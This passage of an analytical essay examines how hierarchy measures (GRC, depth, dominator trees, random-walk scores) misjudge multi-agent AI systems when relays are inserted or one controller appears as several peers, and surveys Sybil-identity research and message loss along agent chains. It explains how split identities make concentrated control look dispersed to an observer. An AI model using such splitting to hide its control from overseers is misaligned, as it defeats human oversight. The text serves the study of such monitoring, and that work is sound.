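The rise from 1.01 to 1.59 is the random-walk score's largest change in any of the four arrangements. It occurs because walkers are more likely to move up at each step. A walker leaves a worker with probability 1/12 in the star, but with probability 1/4 under a relay with four workers. A walker on a relay then moves to the controller with probability 1/3. Relative to the average, walker density settles at 0.40 on each worker, 1.41 on each relay and 6.97 on the controller, so H = √(56.54/16 − 1) = 1.59. The controller's share of the walkers rises from 35 per cent in the star to 44 per cent with relays.

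Czégel and Palla designed their score to rate pyramids higher, and it does so here. In a company with three real managers, the higher score would reflect how the work is shared, since no single boss would have to attend to 12 people. Three agents that only forward messages reduce the controller's number of direct subordinates, but the controller still has to compose all 12 instructions.

Control centrality is 3, the same as for a single relay, because three relays side by side occupy one layer.

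### Relays that share the workers

If two relays each instruct all 12 workers, depth is again 2, but the height of the dominator tree goes back to 1, because neither relay is on every path to a worker.

Georgiadis and Tarjan (2012) state in *Dominator Tree Certification and Independent Spanning Trees* that, for every arrow from an agent v to an agent w, the agent directly above w in the dominator tree must be v or one of v's ancestors. Worker 5 has an arrow from each relay, and only the controller meets this condition for both, so worker 5 is directly below the controller. The other 11 workers and the two relays are also directly below the controller.

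*Safe Sequences via Dominators in DAGs for Path-Covering Problems* (Sena, Rizzi and Tomescu, 2024) proves that in a loop-free graph, an agent dominates some other agent exactly when it is the only one with an arrow to at least one agent. A relay therefore loses its place in the dominator tree's hierarchy once every one of its subordinates has a second boss, and not before. Suppose a system has a single relay with 12 workers, and an engineer connects the workers to a backup relay one by one. After 11 are connected, the tree's height is still 2, because the twelfth worker depends on the original relay alone. The height falls to 1 only when the twelfth is connected, because height measures only the depth of the lowest agent in the tree.

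A flat dominator tree can therefore mean either that the controller instructs every agent directly or that it has spare channels. Georgiadis and Tarjan cite a theorem by the mathematician Robin Whitty that describes these channels. If the dominator tree is flat, two separate trees of arrows lead from the top to every agent, and the two routes to any given agent share only their ends. Here, one tree reaches all the workers through relay A and the other reaches them all through relay B.

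Every path to a worker still passes through at least one of the two relays, although neither relay is on every path. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Finding All Double-Vertex Dominators of a Given Vertex* (2015) extends dominance to sets of nodes, so that a set dominates a node when every path to that node contains at least one member of the set. By this definition, the two relays together dominate every worker. An ordinary dominator tree cannot show this, and a larger tree that included sets would be awkward to build because an agent can have several equally close dominating sets.

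GRC falls furthest in this arrangement. Each relay reaches 12 of the 14 other agents, so its gap is only 2/14:

GRC = (12 + 2 × 2/14) ÷ 14 = 0.878

With three shared relays, GRC would be 0.84, compared with 0.947 for three relays that divide the workers. The extra arrows give every relay nearly the controller's reach, so GRC ranks the relays nearly as high as the controller. The second path lowers GRC because two agents now have wide reach, and it flattens the dominator tree because neither of those agents is indispensable.

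The second path makes very little difference to the random-walk score. A walker leaves a worker with probability 1/12, split equally between the two relays, and moves from a relay to the controller with probability 1/2. The densities settle at 0.71 for each worker, 0.81 for each relay and 4.87 for the controller. This gives H = √(31.04/15 − 1) = 1.03, the same as the score for a single relay to two decimal places.

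### A relay beside direct links

Rooted depth and relative depth differ when the controller keeps its direct links to the workers. Each worker can then get instructions through a chain of one arrow or a chain of two. Rooted depth uses the shorter chain and stays at 1, while relative depth uses the longer one and rises to 2.

According to Suchecki and Hołyst, adding arrows to a loop-free graph can only lower rooted depth and raise relative depth, if it changes them at all. For example, if a controller instructs 12 workers through a single relay and then adds direct links to m of them, rooted depth is 2 − m/12. It falls to 1.5 when half the workers have a direct link and to 1 when all of them do. Relative depth stays at 2 because the relay still instructs every worker and must have a lower number than they do.

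Whether 1 or 2 is the better answer depends on which messages the agents send along the arrows. If the controller sends all its orders directly and the relay only repeats them, the shorter chain describes how the group works. If the controller uses the direct links only for a greeting at start-up and sends all its instructions through the relay, the longer chain is the better description. The command graph is the same in both cases.

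GRC is 0.929, the same as with a single relay and no direct links. Reach depends on whether a path exists, not on its length, and the direct links don't let any agent reach one it couldn't reach before. The dominator tree has a height of 1 because every worker now has a path that avoids the relay. As with a backup, the height would still be 2 if even one worker lacked a direct link.

The random-walk score drops to 0.73, below the star's 1.01. The controller now has 13 direct subordinates, counting the relay, so a walker on the relay moves up with a probability of only 1/13. Walkers leave each worker for the relay with probability 1/24 and for the controller with probability 1/26. They accumulate on the relay, which ends with a density of 2.11, compared with 3.28 for the controller and 0.72 for each worker. These densities give H = √(21.38/14 − 1) = 0.73. The relay holds 15 per cent of all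 walkers, and the controller's share falls to 23 per cent.

A relay with a bypass badly distorts the measure that a relay in series disturbed least. This measure traces instructions to their source by splitting each worker's walkers between its bosses, and it cannot detect that one boss is only repeating the other's instructions.

Under a stricter definition, this graph would not count as a proper hierarchy. Coscia describes a perfect hierarchy as an arborescence, a loop-free graph in which every agent except the head has exactly one incoming arrow. The star, the single relay and the divided relays all qualify. The shared relays and the relay with direct links fail because each worker has two bosses in the graph.

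### Why depth and GRC move in opposite directions

Depth and GRC are more closely tied than their definitions suggest. Suppose that the controller reaches everyone and nobody instructs the controller. Adding up the reach of every agent means counting every pair in which one agent is above another. The same pairs can be counted from below, by asking how many agents each one has above it. If A is the average of that number over all agents except the controller, the GRC formula becomes

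GRC = 1 − (A − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

In a star, every worker has one agent above it, so A = 1 and GRC = 1. With a single relay, the relay has one agent above it and each worker has two, so A = 25/13 and GRC = 1 − (12/13)/13 = 0.929. With shared relays, each worker has three agents above it, A rises to 38/14, and GRC falls to 0.878.

In any graph where each agent has at most one boss, the number of agents above an agent is its depth. GRC then falls as the average depth rises, provided the number of agents stays the same. Inserting a relay also adds an agent, which tends to raise GRC, but inserting one into a star always lowers GRC overall, because only a star can score 1.

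If the controller hands j of the 12 workers to a relay and keeps the rest, the workers' average depth is 1 + j/12 and GRC is 1 − j/169. Each worker moved behind the relay therefore raises average depth by 1/12 and lowers GRC by about 0.006.

Placing a single relay in front of all the workers doubles depth, however many workers there are, but lowers GRC by only n/(n + 1)² for n workers, or roughly 1/n in a large group. GRC falls from 1 to 0.81 with three workers, to 0.99 with 100, and to 0.999 with 1,000. Mones and colleagues tested GRC on simulated graphs of 2,000 nodes, where one relay would hardly have changed the score. Groups of AI agents are often much smaller, and in small groups the disagreement between depth and GRC is large enough to change a comparison between two systems.

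This is the opposite of what the work on random graphs alone would suggest. Suchecki and Hołyst point out that depth and GRC rise and fall together as a random graph gets denser, and they attribute this to both quantities measuring hierarchy. But in their graphs, fragmentation lowers both when arrows are few, and loops lower both when arrows are many. Inserting a relay into a star produces neither fragmentation nor loops.

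GRC and the random-walk score also rose together in *Emergent hierarchy through conductance-based node constraints* (Diggans, Fish and Bollt, 2021). The study grew networks of 2,000 nodes in which new nodes preferred to link to well-connected ones, and gave each node a limit on its number of links. Tighter limits raised both measures, because a node that could take no more direct links still gained indirect ones. Once the average limit was down to about six, further tightening lowered the random-walk score, as the networks became more like chains. GRC rose in this study because it was quite low in the networks grown without limits, whereas adding relays to a star would lower GRC because a star already has the maximum value.

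For the same reason, relays usually lower GRC, but not always. If a controller heads a chain of 11 other agents and also instructs one worker directly, GRC is 0.618. Putting a relay between the controller and that worker raises GRC to 0.669, because the group now has two agents near the top (the relay at depth 1 and the worker at depth 2) instead of one, which lowers the average depth of the whole group. Average depth over the leaves rises from 6 to 6.5, so both measures rise in this case. Such lopsided graphs are probably rare in designed groups, but a group that delegates freely could grow into one.

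### Relays as measurement error

Every graph accurately records who sent instructions to whom. But if the observer wants to measure who decides what the workers do, the star is the right graph in all four cases, and any departure from its values is an error.

*Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (2017) uses a list of six errors in network data: missing nodes, missing arrows, false nodes, false arrows, several nodes wrongly merged into one, and one node wrongly split into several. A single relay combines three of them. Compared with the star, its graph has one false node and 13 false arrows, and it lacks all 12 arrows from the controller to the workers. A relay beside direct links has the same false node and 13 false arrows, but no missing arrows. Its random-walk score is still much further from the star's than the single relay's score is, so the number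 of mistakes in a graph does not reliably indicate the error in a measure.

The position of the mistakes matters more. If an observer mistakenly lists one extra worker under the controller, the graph gains one false node and one false arrow, but depth, GRC, dominator height and control centrality do not change. A relay is also one false node, but it changes all four measures because it stands between the controller and everyone else. Studies of measurement error often assume that errors fall at random, for example that every node is equally likely to be missing from the data. Estimates based on that assumption would therefore underestimate how much relays distort a measure.

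An observer also cannot infer the arrangement from a score. A GRC of 0.929 with 14 agents is consistent with a single relay, with or without direct links beside it. It is also consistent with a real manager in the same position, in which case 0.929 would be the right value and the star would be the wrong graph. Using several measures together narrows this down a little. If the rooted depth is 1 and the relative depth is 2, some agents have both a short and a long chain above them. If the depth is 2 and the dominator height is 1, the middle layer has spare paths. But both findings describe only the arrows, and they would be the same if the agents in the middle were making every decision themselves.

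## What happens when one controller appears as several peers?

A relay changes the middle of the command graph but leaves the controller at the top. When one controller appears as several peers, the graph no longer has a single top, and GRC can fall much further than it does with a relay. With three peers and 12 workers, GRC drops from 1 to 0.245, while depth stays at 1.

### Peers with no recorded link

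Suppose m apparent peers divide n workers equally, and nothing in the record connects the peers to each other. The graph has n + m agents. Each peer reaches its own n/m workers out of n + m − 1 other agents, which is the highest reach in the graph. The peers all tie at this value, so none of them has a gap. The workers reach nobody, so each of the n workers has a gap equal to the highest reach:

GRC = n × (n/m) ÷ (n + m − 1)²

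For three peers and 12 workers, this is 12 × 4 ÷ 14² = 48/196 = 0.245.

| Peers | Workers under each | GRC | Random-walk score (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.426 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.245 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.160 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.083 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.023 | 1.00 |

A relay leaves the widest reach in the graph unchanged. Splitting the controller lowers it, from all the other agents to four of 14.

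A larger group does not prevent this drop either. With 1,200 workers, a single relay would lower GRC only to 0.999, but a controller appearing as three peers would lower it to 0.332. As the number of workers grows, the formula approaches 1/m, where m is the number of peers, so a controller appearing as two peers always lowers the score by at least half.

GRC falls less, and is therefore less misleading, when the workers are split unequally among the three peers than when they are split equally. If one peer has ten workers and the other two have one each, the widest reach is 10/14 and GRC is 0.704. If each peer instructs all 12 workers, GRC is 0.735.

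The split does not change depth. The graph now has three roots, but it still has 12 pairs of a root and a leaf, each joined by a chain of length 1, so D = 12/12 = 1. Suchecki and Hołyst point out that an observer can keep the depths below each root separate instead of averaging them. Here each depth would be 1, though the list would at least show that there are three roots.

No agent can reach all the others, so an observer has to build a separate dominator tree for each peer. Each tree has a height of 1. Control centrality is 2 for every peer, as it was for the controller.

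The random-walk score rises after the split, making the group look slightly more hierarchical, even though GRC falls by three quarters. The three stars are separate and identical, so the score is the same as for one star with four workers. As with divided relays, smaller departments make walkers more likely to move up, and each peer ends up with 68 per cent of the walkers in its own star.

### Peers that instruct one another

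Now let each of the three peers also send instructions to the other two. Every peer can reach the other peers and, through them, all 12 workers. All three have a reach of 1 and every worker has a gap of 1:

GRC = n ÷ (n + m − 1) = 12/14 = 0.857

With two peers it is 12/13, or 0.923. Six more arrows reverse most of the fall, and the first of them has the largest effect. If the record contains one instruction from peer A to peer B, A reaches nine of the 14 other agents and GRC rises from 0.245 to 0.602. The formula doesn't use the content of messages, so a single greeting that the observer logs as a command is enough to cause this rise.

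Rooted depth requires a root, and the graph no longer has one because each peer now has arrows coming in. Loop collapse solves this by treating the three peers as one node. According to Suchecki and Hołyst, a collapsed loop can serve as the root if no arrows enter it from outside. None do here, so the depth is 1 again.

Loop collapse gives the right depth if the three peers are really one agent, but it would give the same depth for three independent agents who argue over every instruction.

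The dominator tree can start from any peer. If it starts from A, the other two peers and A's four workers sit one level down, and the remaining eight workers sit below their own peers, so the height is 2.

### Putting the controller back

An observer who learns about the common controller can correct the graph in one of two ways, depending on what the controller is. If it is a fourth agent whose orders are missing from the log, the observer can add it as a node with an arrow to each peer. This produces the same graph as three relays that divide the workers, with a GRC of 0.947 and a depth of 2. If the peers are three identities of a single agent, the observer can merge them into one node, which restores the original star.

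| | Three peers, no links | Three peers, linked both ways | Controller added | Peers merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Arrows | 12 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| GRC | 0.245 | 0.857 | 0.947 | 1 |
| Rooted depth | 1 | none (1 after loop collapse) | 2 | 1 |
| Height of dominator tree | 1 in each star | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Random-walk score (λ = 4) | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.59 | 1.01 |
| Highest control centrality | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

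Adding the controller to the graph, with one node and three arrows, corrects most of the error in GRC. An error of 0.053 remains because the graph still counts the peers as separate agents. If they only forward the controller's decisions, merging them into the controller removes this error too.

Partial knowledge helps less. An observer who learns that two of the three peers are the same agent, and merges only those two, gets one peer with eight workers and one with four. GRC is then 0.592, well below 1.

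Mones and colleagues convert nested hierarchies into flow hierarchies by giving each group a virtual node and drawing arrows from larger groups to the smaller ones inside them. An observer could follow this precedent and add a node for the company that runs the three peers, even though the company doesn't appear in the data. But the new arrows would only show that the peers belong to the company, and the observer would still need a reason to read the arrows as commands.

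The GRC formula works as designed in all four columns. The values differ because the observer entered a different list of agents or a different set of links between them, and the formula cannot correct either.

### What counts as one agent?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, opens with an imagined agent that starts 17 instances of itself to optimise a network. It asks whether these are one agent or 17, and whether to count by model, instance or shared goal. The choice can determine the result of a hierarchy measure.

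Counting each model as one node does not work for a command graph. The controller and all 12 workers may run on the same model, and merging them would leave a single node with no arrows, for which GRC is undefined (0 divided by 0). One controller can also direct peers that run on models from three different companies, and counting by model would not merge those peers into one node.

Counting by operator has the same defect. If one company runs every agent, they all become one node, and the observer learns nothing about how authority is arranged inside the company. Counting by operator makes sense only for measuring how much of a larger network each company commands.

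A shared memory is more relevant to whether several peers have one controller, but an observer has to know who writes to it as well as who reads it. If three peers read their plan from a file that only a fourth agent can edit, the fourth agent decides for all of them. But if every peer can edit the file, they may use it to settle their disagreements, and merging them into one agent would hide a real division of authority.

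A shared goal is too broad a test for whether several agents are one controller, because every worker in a well-designed team shares the controller's goal. It is also hard to observe. *How to Count AIs* notes that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

A better rule, based on effective control, is to count two peers as one for this purpose if changing a single decision would change what both tell their workers. Sharing a model, a company or a file matters only as a clue to where that decision comes from.

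The rule can give different answers for different decisions. Suppose a controller chooses the language that 12 workers translate an archive into, and each of three peers assigns files to its own workers. The correct graph is the star for choosing the language, with a GRC of 1, and three separate stars for assigning files, with a GRC of 0.245. Neither number describes the whole group, so an observer should say which decision a score refers to.

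The number of decision-makers can also change over time. As *How to Count AIs* points out, someone who copies an agent can copy only the model's weights, the weights and the system prompt (its standing instructions), or the entire conversation so far. Three copies made with the whole conversation begin with the same plan and the same reasons for it. After an hour of separate work, they have different contexts, and one may revise the plan without the others. The group could go from one decision-maker to three in that hour with no change in the command graph.

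Other purposes need different counts. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a machine breaks should count three copies on three machines as three, even if they all follow the same orders. A court may need a defendant that still exists after the instances have shut down.

### Why separate identities prove little

Merging the right peers requires knowing which identities share a controller, which is difficult in an open network. The classic account, *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), distinguishes an entity, which acts, from an identity, the label by which others know it. A computer with no direct physical knowledge of a remote entity can observe only identities. To determine which identities belong to different entities, it can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or identities it has already accepted.

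An entity that tests its peers directly can only ask them to do something that one entity could not do alone. Douceur describes three such tests: answering within a short time, storing a large block of data that cannot be compressed, and solving a computational puzzle. All three measure resources, so an entity with three times the minimum resources can pass for three entities. The tests must also run simultaneously, or one entity can pass them repeatedly under new names, using the same resources each time.

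Relying on others to vouch for newcomers does not help much. If an identity needs q others to vouch for it, any q dishonest entities can vouch for as many false identities as they like. Even a single weak entity can gain several identities if honest agents test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 12 honest agents, and an identity needs three of them to vouch for it. The entity can present one name to the first three agents, a second name to the next three, and so on, until it has four accepted identities.

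Douceur concludes that without a central authority, a system can keep identities distinct only if all entities have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are dishonest entities in the system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. They look at least as unrealistic for AI agents, whose operators differ greatly in computing power.

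This argument applies directly to apparent peers in open networks such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which one operator can run several accounts. It is much weaker inside a single company, which already acts as the central authority because it started the agents and can check which process is which. If the company's command graph shows one controller as three peers, the likely cause is poor logging.

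A trusted authority would not solve the whole problem, though. Douceur's tests establish that identities have separate resources, but measuring hierarchy requires knowing whether they make separate decisions. Three agents that run on three machines but follow one plan would pass every test without cheating. An authority could truthfully certify them as three distinct agents without establishing who commands them, and GRC would still be 0.245.

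### Scores that ignore names

Reputation systems face a similar difficulty, since false identities can praise one another. The best-known theoretical result is from *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005). Loiseau (2016) states it in the lecture notes *Network Economics*, using a graph whose nodes are agents and whose arrows represent trust. A function that scores the nodes is symmetric if swapping the nodes' names only swaps their scores. The function is rank-sybilproof if no agent can use false identities to overtake an agent ranked above it. The theorem is that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, even if the attacker may add only one false identity.

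Suppose an agent near the bottom of the ranking can create unlimited false identities and uses them to build an exact copy of the whole network. Because the ranking function ignores names, the copy of the top agent must score as high as the top agent does. The attacker then controls an identity tied for first place.

The theorem itself does not apply to GRC because it concerns rankings of individual agents and an attacker who wants to rank higher. GRC is one number for a whole graph, and the worry here is that it comes out too low. The theorem's step about names still applies, because GRC, relative depth and the random-walk score all depend only on the pattern of arrows. If one controller with three identities produces the same pattern as three independent controllers, these measures must give both groups the same score.

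Reputation systems can escape the theorem by giving up symmetry and measuring trust from a chosen starting point. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for marketplaces of AI agents, calculates how much trust can flow from a buyer to a new provider through providers the buyer already knows. The new provider's score can never exceed the total the buyer has settled with those known providers, because all the trust has to flow through those links, which an attacker cannot alter.

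This kind of ceiling doesn't help when a controller appears as three peers, because it only stops agents from looking more important than they are, and the split makes the controller look less important. A trusted starting point can still help rooted depth and the dominator tree if the observer knows which agent wrote the plan. But the record must also include the arrows from that agent to the peers, and the original problem was that those arrows were missing. Standard GRC doesn't let the observer choose a starting point, because Mones and colleagues deliberately defined it without any parameters for the observer to set.

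Another part of this literature transfers better. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) adds up the scores of all an attacker's identities instead of looking at the best one. It shows that the kind of flow measure *Anduin* uses can keep every false identity's score below a limit and still let the attacker profit without bound by creating more identities. Reach behaves similarly when a controller splits. Each of the three peers reaches only 4/14 of the other agents, or 0.286, but together they reach 12/14, or 0.857. Adding up reach works here because no worker has two bosses. If the peers shared workers, the observer would have to count each worker only once.

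Stannat and colleagues also merge all of an attacker's identities into one node and recalculate the scores to find out what the attacker earned honestly. The same operation turns the three peers back into a star. In a proof, they can specify which identities belong to the attacker, but they acknowledge that the other agents in the network cannot tell.

Some defences try to find false identities from the graph alone. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes two, SybilGuard and SybilRank, which spread trust outwards from honest agents by short random walks. They assume that honest agents are well connected to each other and have few links to the false identities. A command graph of three separate stars fits neither assumption, because it has no well-connected honest region and every peer is linked to real workers.

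### Real peers who agree

Merging can be a mistake, because three real peers who agree would produce the same graph. Three independent orchestrators, each with four workers, might settle on the same plan for an archive. If their discussion isn't logged, the graph has three stars and a GRC of 0.245, which is correct here. An observer who merged them would report a GRC of 1, an error as large as the one merging is supposed to fix.

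The objection is right about the graph, and it also means that agreement between peers can't be used as a test for a shared controller. Copies of one model with similar prompts may well choose the same plan without consulting each other or obeying anyone. A rule that merged peers whenever their instructions matched would count any group of like-minded agents as a single controller.

The two cases differ in how many workers change what they do when a plan changes. If one controller stands behind the three peers and changes the plan, all 12 workers do something different. If the peers are independent and A alone changes it, only A's four workers do, unless A persuades the other peers. Tests for common control have to detect this difference. Without that evidence, an observer can still report both values with their assumptions, 0.245 if the peers are independent and 1 if they are one agent.

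Three orchestrators who always agree can direct 12 workers as firmly as one controller can, and Tomašev and colleagues include collectives of agents among the things they want to keep from gaining too much power. But an overseer should respond differently to a coalition than to one controller with three identities. Replacing one member of a coalition puts four workers under new direction and may end the agreement. If one controller is behind all three orchestrators, replacing one identity achieves very little, because the controller still directs the other eight workers and can return under a new name.

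## Does control survive the passage through intermediaries?

A controller can keep full control through any number of intermediaries if each one passes on its decisions accurately. The earlier tables assume that relays forward every instruction word for word, but language models often rewrite a message before sending it on. In recent experiments, a strong model told to preserve a message lost almost nothing over six handoffs. In another experiment, where the first agent had to analyse a question without answering it, much of what the next agent needed was lost after one handoff.

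### Control as the effect of a decision

To put a number on effective control, an observer can run the system twice, with a different decision from the controller each time and everything else the same, and count the workers that act differently:

E = (workers whose actions change) ÷ (all workers)

Suppose the controller tells 12 workers to translate an archive into French in the first run and into German in the second. If all 12 switch to German, E = 12/12 = 1. If a relay fails to pass the new instruction to three workers and they continue in French, E = 9/12 = 0.75. The formula doesn't use the command graph, so adding relays changes E only if they change what the workers do.

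"Everything else" means the models, prompts, tools and files, but not the messages that the relays send. If the observer held those messages fixed too, the new decision could never reach the workers, and E would be 0 for any controller that works through a relay.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so some workers may act differently in the second run even if the controller makes the same decision. The observer therefore also needs a pair of runs with identical decisions. If two of the 12 workers change in that pair, and 11 change after a new decision, the decision probably accounts for about nine of the 11 changes.

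A high E shows that the controller influences the workers, but not that they obey it. If a relay swapped "French" and "German" in every message, all 12 workers would respond to each new decision and E would be 1, though none of them would do what the controller wanted. To measure obedience, the observer has to count the workers that carried out the new decision.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) made a comparison of this kind with chains of six language-model agents. Each chain passed along a work brief containing 12 facts, such as who owned a task and how many days remained. After the third agent, Zeng copied the message, replaced the owner's name in the copy with a name from outside the brief, and sent both versions through the remaining three agents. In one brief, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov.

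The relays, which ran on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, passed on the replacement name about as reliably as the original. The new name was still in the final message in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the message format. In the unaltered versions, the original name survived in 86 to 100 per cent. These figures cover only the 164 of the 200 chains in which the original name had lasted until the third agent.

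Zeng tested whether structured messages correct errors and found that they don't. This helps a controller, because a relay that preserves whatever it receives will also preserve the controller's revised instructions. The test tracked the content of messages, but not what a worker did after reading them.

### How small errors add up

A hop is one handoff, or one arrow in the command graph. If each hop passes an instruction on correctly with probability q, and errors at different hops are independent, the instruction survives d hops with probability

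q^d

An instruction survives four hops with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.961 if q = 0.99, and 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if q = 0.9. This probability falls below one half at the 69th hop if q = 0.99, and at the seventh if q = 0.9.

Depth therefore causes no loss of control if relays are perfect, but it matters a good deal if they are unreliable. If each hop preserves an instruction with probability q = 0.9, a controller that instructs 12 workers directly can expect 10.8 of them to get the right instruction. With a relay in between, each instruction takes two hops, and the expected number falls to 9.7.

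Dividing the workers among three relays leaves this average at 9.7 but changes how the failures cluster. Suppose every worker needs the same instruction. With a single relay, one error on the way to the relay misleads all 12 workers, which happens 10 per cent of the time. With three relays, such errors mislead all 12 only if all three messages go wrong, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent.

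A second route can also protect an instruction. In the arrangement with two shared relays, each worker gets every instruction by two routes of two hops each. With q = 0.9, each route delivers a correct copy with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Both fail with probability 0.19² = 0.036, so at least one correct copy arrives with probability 0.964.

That figure assumes that the worker can recognise the correct copy. It can if a failure means that a message never arrives, because the copy that does arrive must be right. But if a failure means that a wrong message arrives, the worker may hold two conflicting orders. Choosing between them at random brings the probability back to exactly where it was with one route:

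0.81² + (2 × 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 2) = 0.81

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that standard agent designs give a receiver no way to check a message against what the sender meant. Where this assumption holds, 0.964 is too high. A third independent route would let the worker take a majority vote, and at least two of the three copies would be correct with probability 0.905. The worker could also ask the controller whenever two copies disagree.

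The calculation also assumes that the routes fail independently, but two relays that run on the same model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The worker then receives the same wrong instruction twice and has no reason to question it.

### Control loss in firms

Economists have long studied this problem in companies. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) models firms in which control weakens from one layer to the next, which limits how large they can profitably grow.

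A simplified example shows how such a limit arises. Suppose 90 per cent of what the top intends survives each hop, every boss has six subordinates, and a worker's wage is two-thirds of what the worker would produce by following those intentions exactly. With three hops between the top and the workers, each worker produces 0.9³ = 0.729 of that amount, which covers the wage. A fourth hop lowers output to 0.656, just below the wage. Even ignoring the managers' pay, the firm should stop at three hops and 6³ = 216 workers.

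Later work showed that such results depend heavily on why control is lost. Calvo et al. attributed the loss to supervision and concluded that the number of layers may limit a firm's size if employees know when someone is monitoring them. It imposes no limit if they can't tell, because they must then always assume that a supervisor may be watching. Surprise inspections would do less to stop a relay agent from miscopying a number, because the mistake has nothing to do with effort.

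Williamson's model was also static. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, let the quality of communication between layers change over time. They conjecture from simulations that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They reach the same conclusion for organisations without a hierarchy, so the result is a weak argument against adding layers in particular.

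*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates firms with three to 11 levels and compares three remedies: mentoring, stronger ties between bosses and subordinates, and dual hierarchies. Dual hierarchies resemble the second route in the example above.

The comparison with firms is limited because software can copy a file without changing a character, whereas a human manager can't repeat a long briefing perfectly. If a relay has a tool that forwards the original message, q can be very close to 1 however weak the relay's model is. Losses become likely when the relay has to restate the message in its own words.

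### What a relay cannot restore

Information theory sets a limit on what can come out of a chain of relays. Let D be the controller's decision, R the relay's message and W the worker's action. If the worker learns about the decision only through the relay's message, then

I(D; W) ≤ I(D; R)

Here, I(D; R) is the mutual information between the decision and the message, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This rule, called the data-processing inequality, holds at every hop, so a relay can't pass on more information about the decision than it received.

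Suppose the controller is equally likely to choose French, Spanish, German or Dutch. Its choice contains two bits of information. If a relay reports only whether the language is Romance or Germanic, it passes on only one of those bits. The worker must then guess between two languages, and no later relay, however capable, can work out from that message which one the controller chose.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to teams of language models, whose messages to one another can't contain more information about the right answer than the context they came from. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) similarly prove that a loop-free network of agents can't make better decisions on average than a single ideal decision-maker with the same evidence.

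Ao and colleagues also show how the loss builds up along a chain. If Y is the correct answer and M₀, M₁ and so on are the successive messages, the total loss under a standard scoring rule (logarithmic loss) is

Σ I(Y; Mₖ₋₁ | Mₖ)

Each term is the information about the answer that was in one message and is missing from the next. No term can be negative, so a later agent cannot recover what an earlier one lost. But a term can be zero, so in theory a chain of 100 relays could lose nothing, even though a single relay could lose everything.

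The limit applies only while the relay is the worker's sole source of information about the decision. A worker that can open the controller's plan or ask the controller a question can recover what the relay left out. In a revised version of their paper, Ao and colleagues distinguish going back to the source, which can give an agent new information, from thinking more about the same reports, which helps it use what it already has.

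Real agents also fall short of the ideal decision-maker. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* acknowledges that when a single model uses its context poorly, a well-designed team may recover more of the relevant information. A relay could similarly help a controller, since a worker might follow one clear sentence from a relay more reliably than the same sentence in the middle of a 50-page plan.

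### Language models in a chain

Zeng measured how much of a message survives when language models write it out again at each hop. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and was told to reissue the whole brief in a given format. To find the share of facts that remained, Zeng had a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, answer 12 questions about the brief from each message alone.

When DeepSeek-v4-flash also acted as the relay, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts remained after six hops in each of the five formats. Ordinary prose preserved all of them once the agents were told to keep every fact, number and name exact. Giving each agent some analysis to do made the messages 24 to 53 per cent longer but changed the share of surviving facts by less than two percentage points.

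With the small model as the relay, 61 to 82 per cent of the facts remained after six hops. The table compares four of the formats with the q^d prediction, which assumes that every hop loses the same proportion of facts as the first. JSON is a structured text format, here with six fixed headings.

| Format, small model | Share kept after one hop | Predicted after six hops (q⁶) | Share kept after six hops |
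|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with an instruction to be exact | 0.962 | 0.79 | 0.817 |
| JSON with fixed headings | 0.800 | 0.26 | 0.753 |
| Subject, predicate and object on each line | 0.819 | 0.30 | 0.612 |
| Name and value on each line | 0.765 | 0.20 | 0.623 |

The prediction is close for prose and far too low for the other three. The small model lost about a fifth of the facts when it turned prose into a rigid format, but copying a message already in that format was much easier. With JSON, each later hop kept almost 99 per cent of what it received. An observer who measured only the first hop would expect the controller to lose most of its control over six hops, when it would lose about a quarter.

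Zeng advises choosing the format to suit the weakest relay in the chain. Prose with a precise instruction did best over six hops, but after the first hop it lost facts faster than JSON did. If those rates continued, JSON would overtake prose around the ninth or tenth hop. Zeng tested only two main models and used artificial briefs, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Replacing the owner's name had no detectable effect on the other 11 facts. This is evidence against another premise of *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, that small deviations grow as they pass from agent to agent. The evidence is limited because nothing else in the brief depended on the owner's name. A wrong deadline might lead later agents to change several other dates.

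Earlier experiments with longer chains found far greater losses. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with seven to nine billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received compensation because a rock hit it.

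When the Llama model translated news articles, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. The worst results came from a chain with four intermediate languages and two models. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, its factuality score was 0.054, where 1 means that every claim still matches the original.

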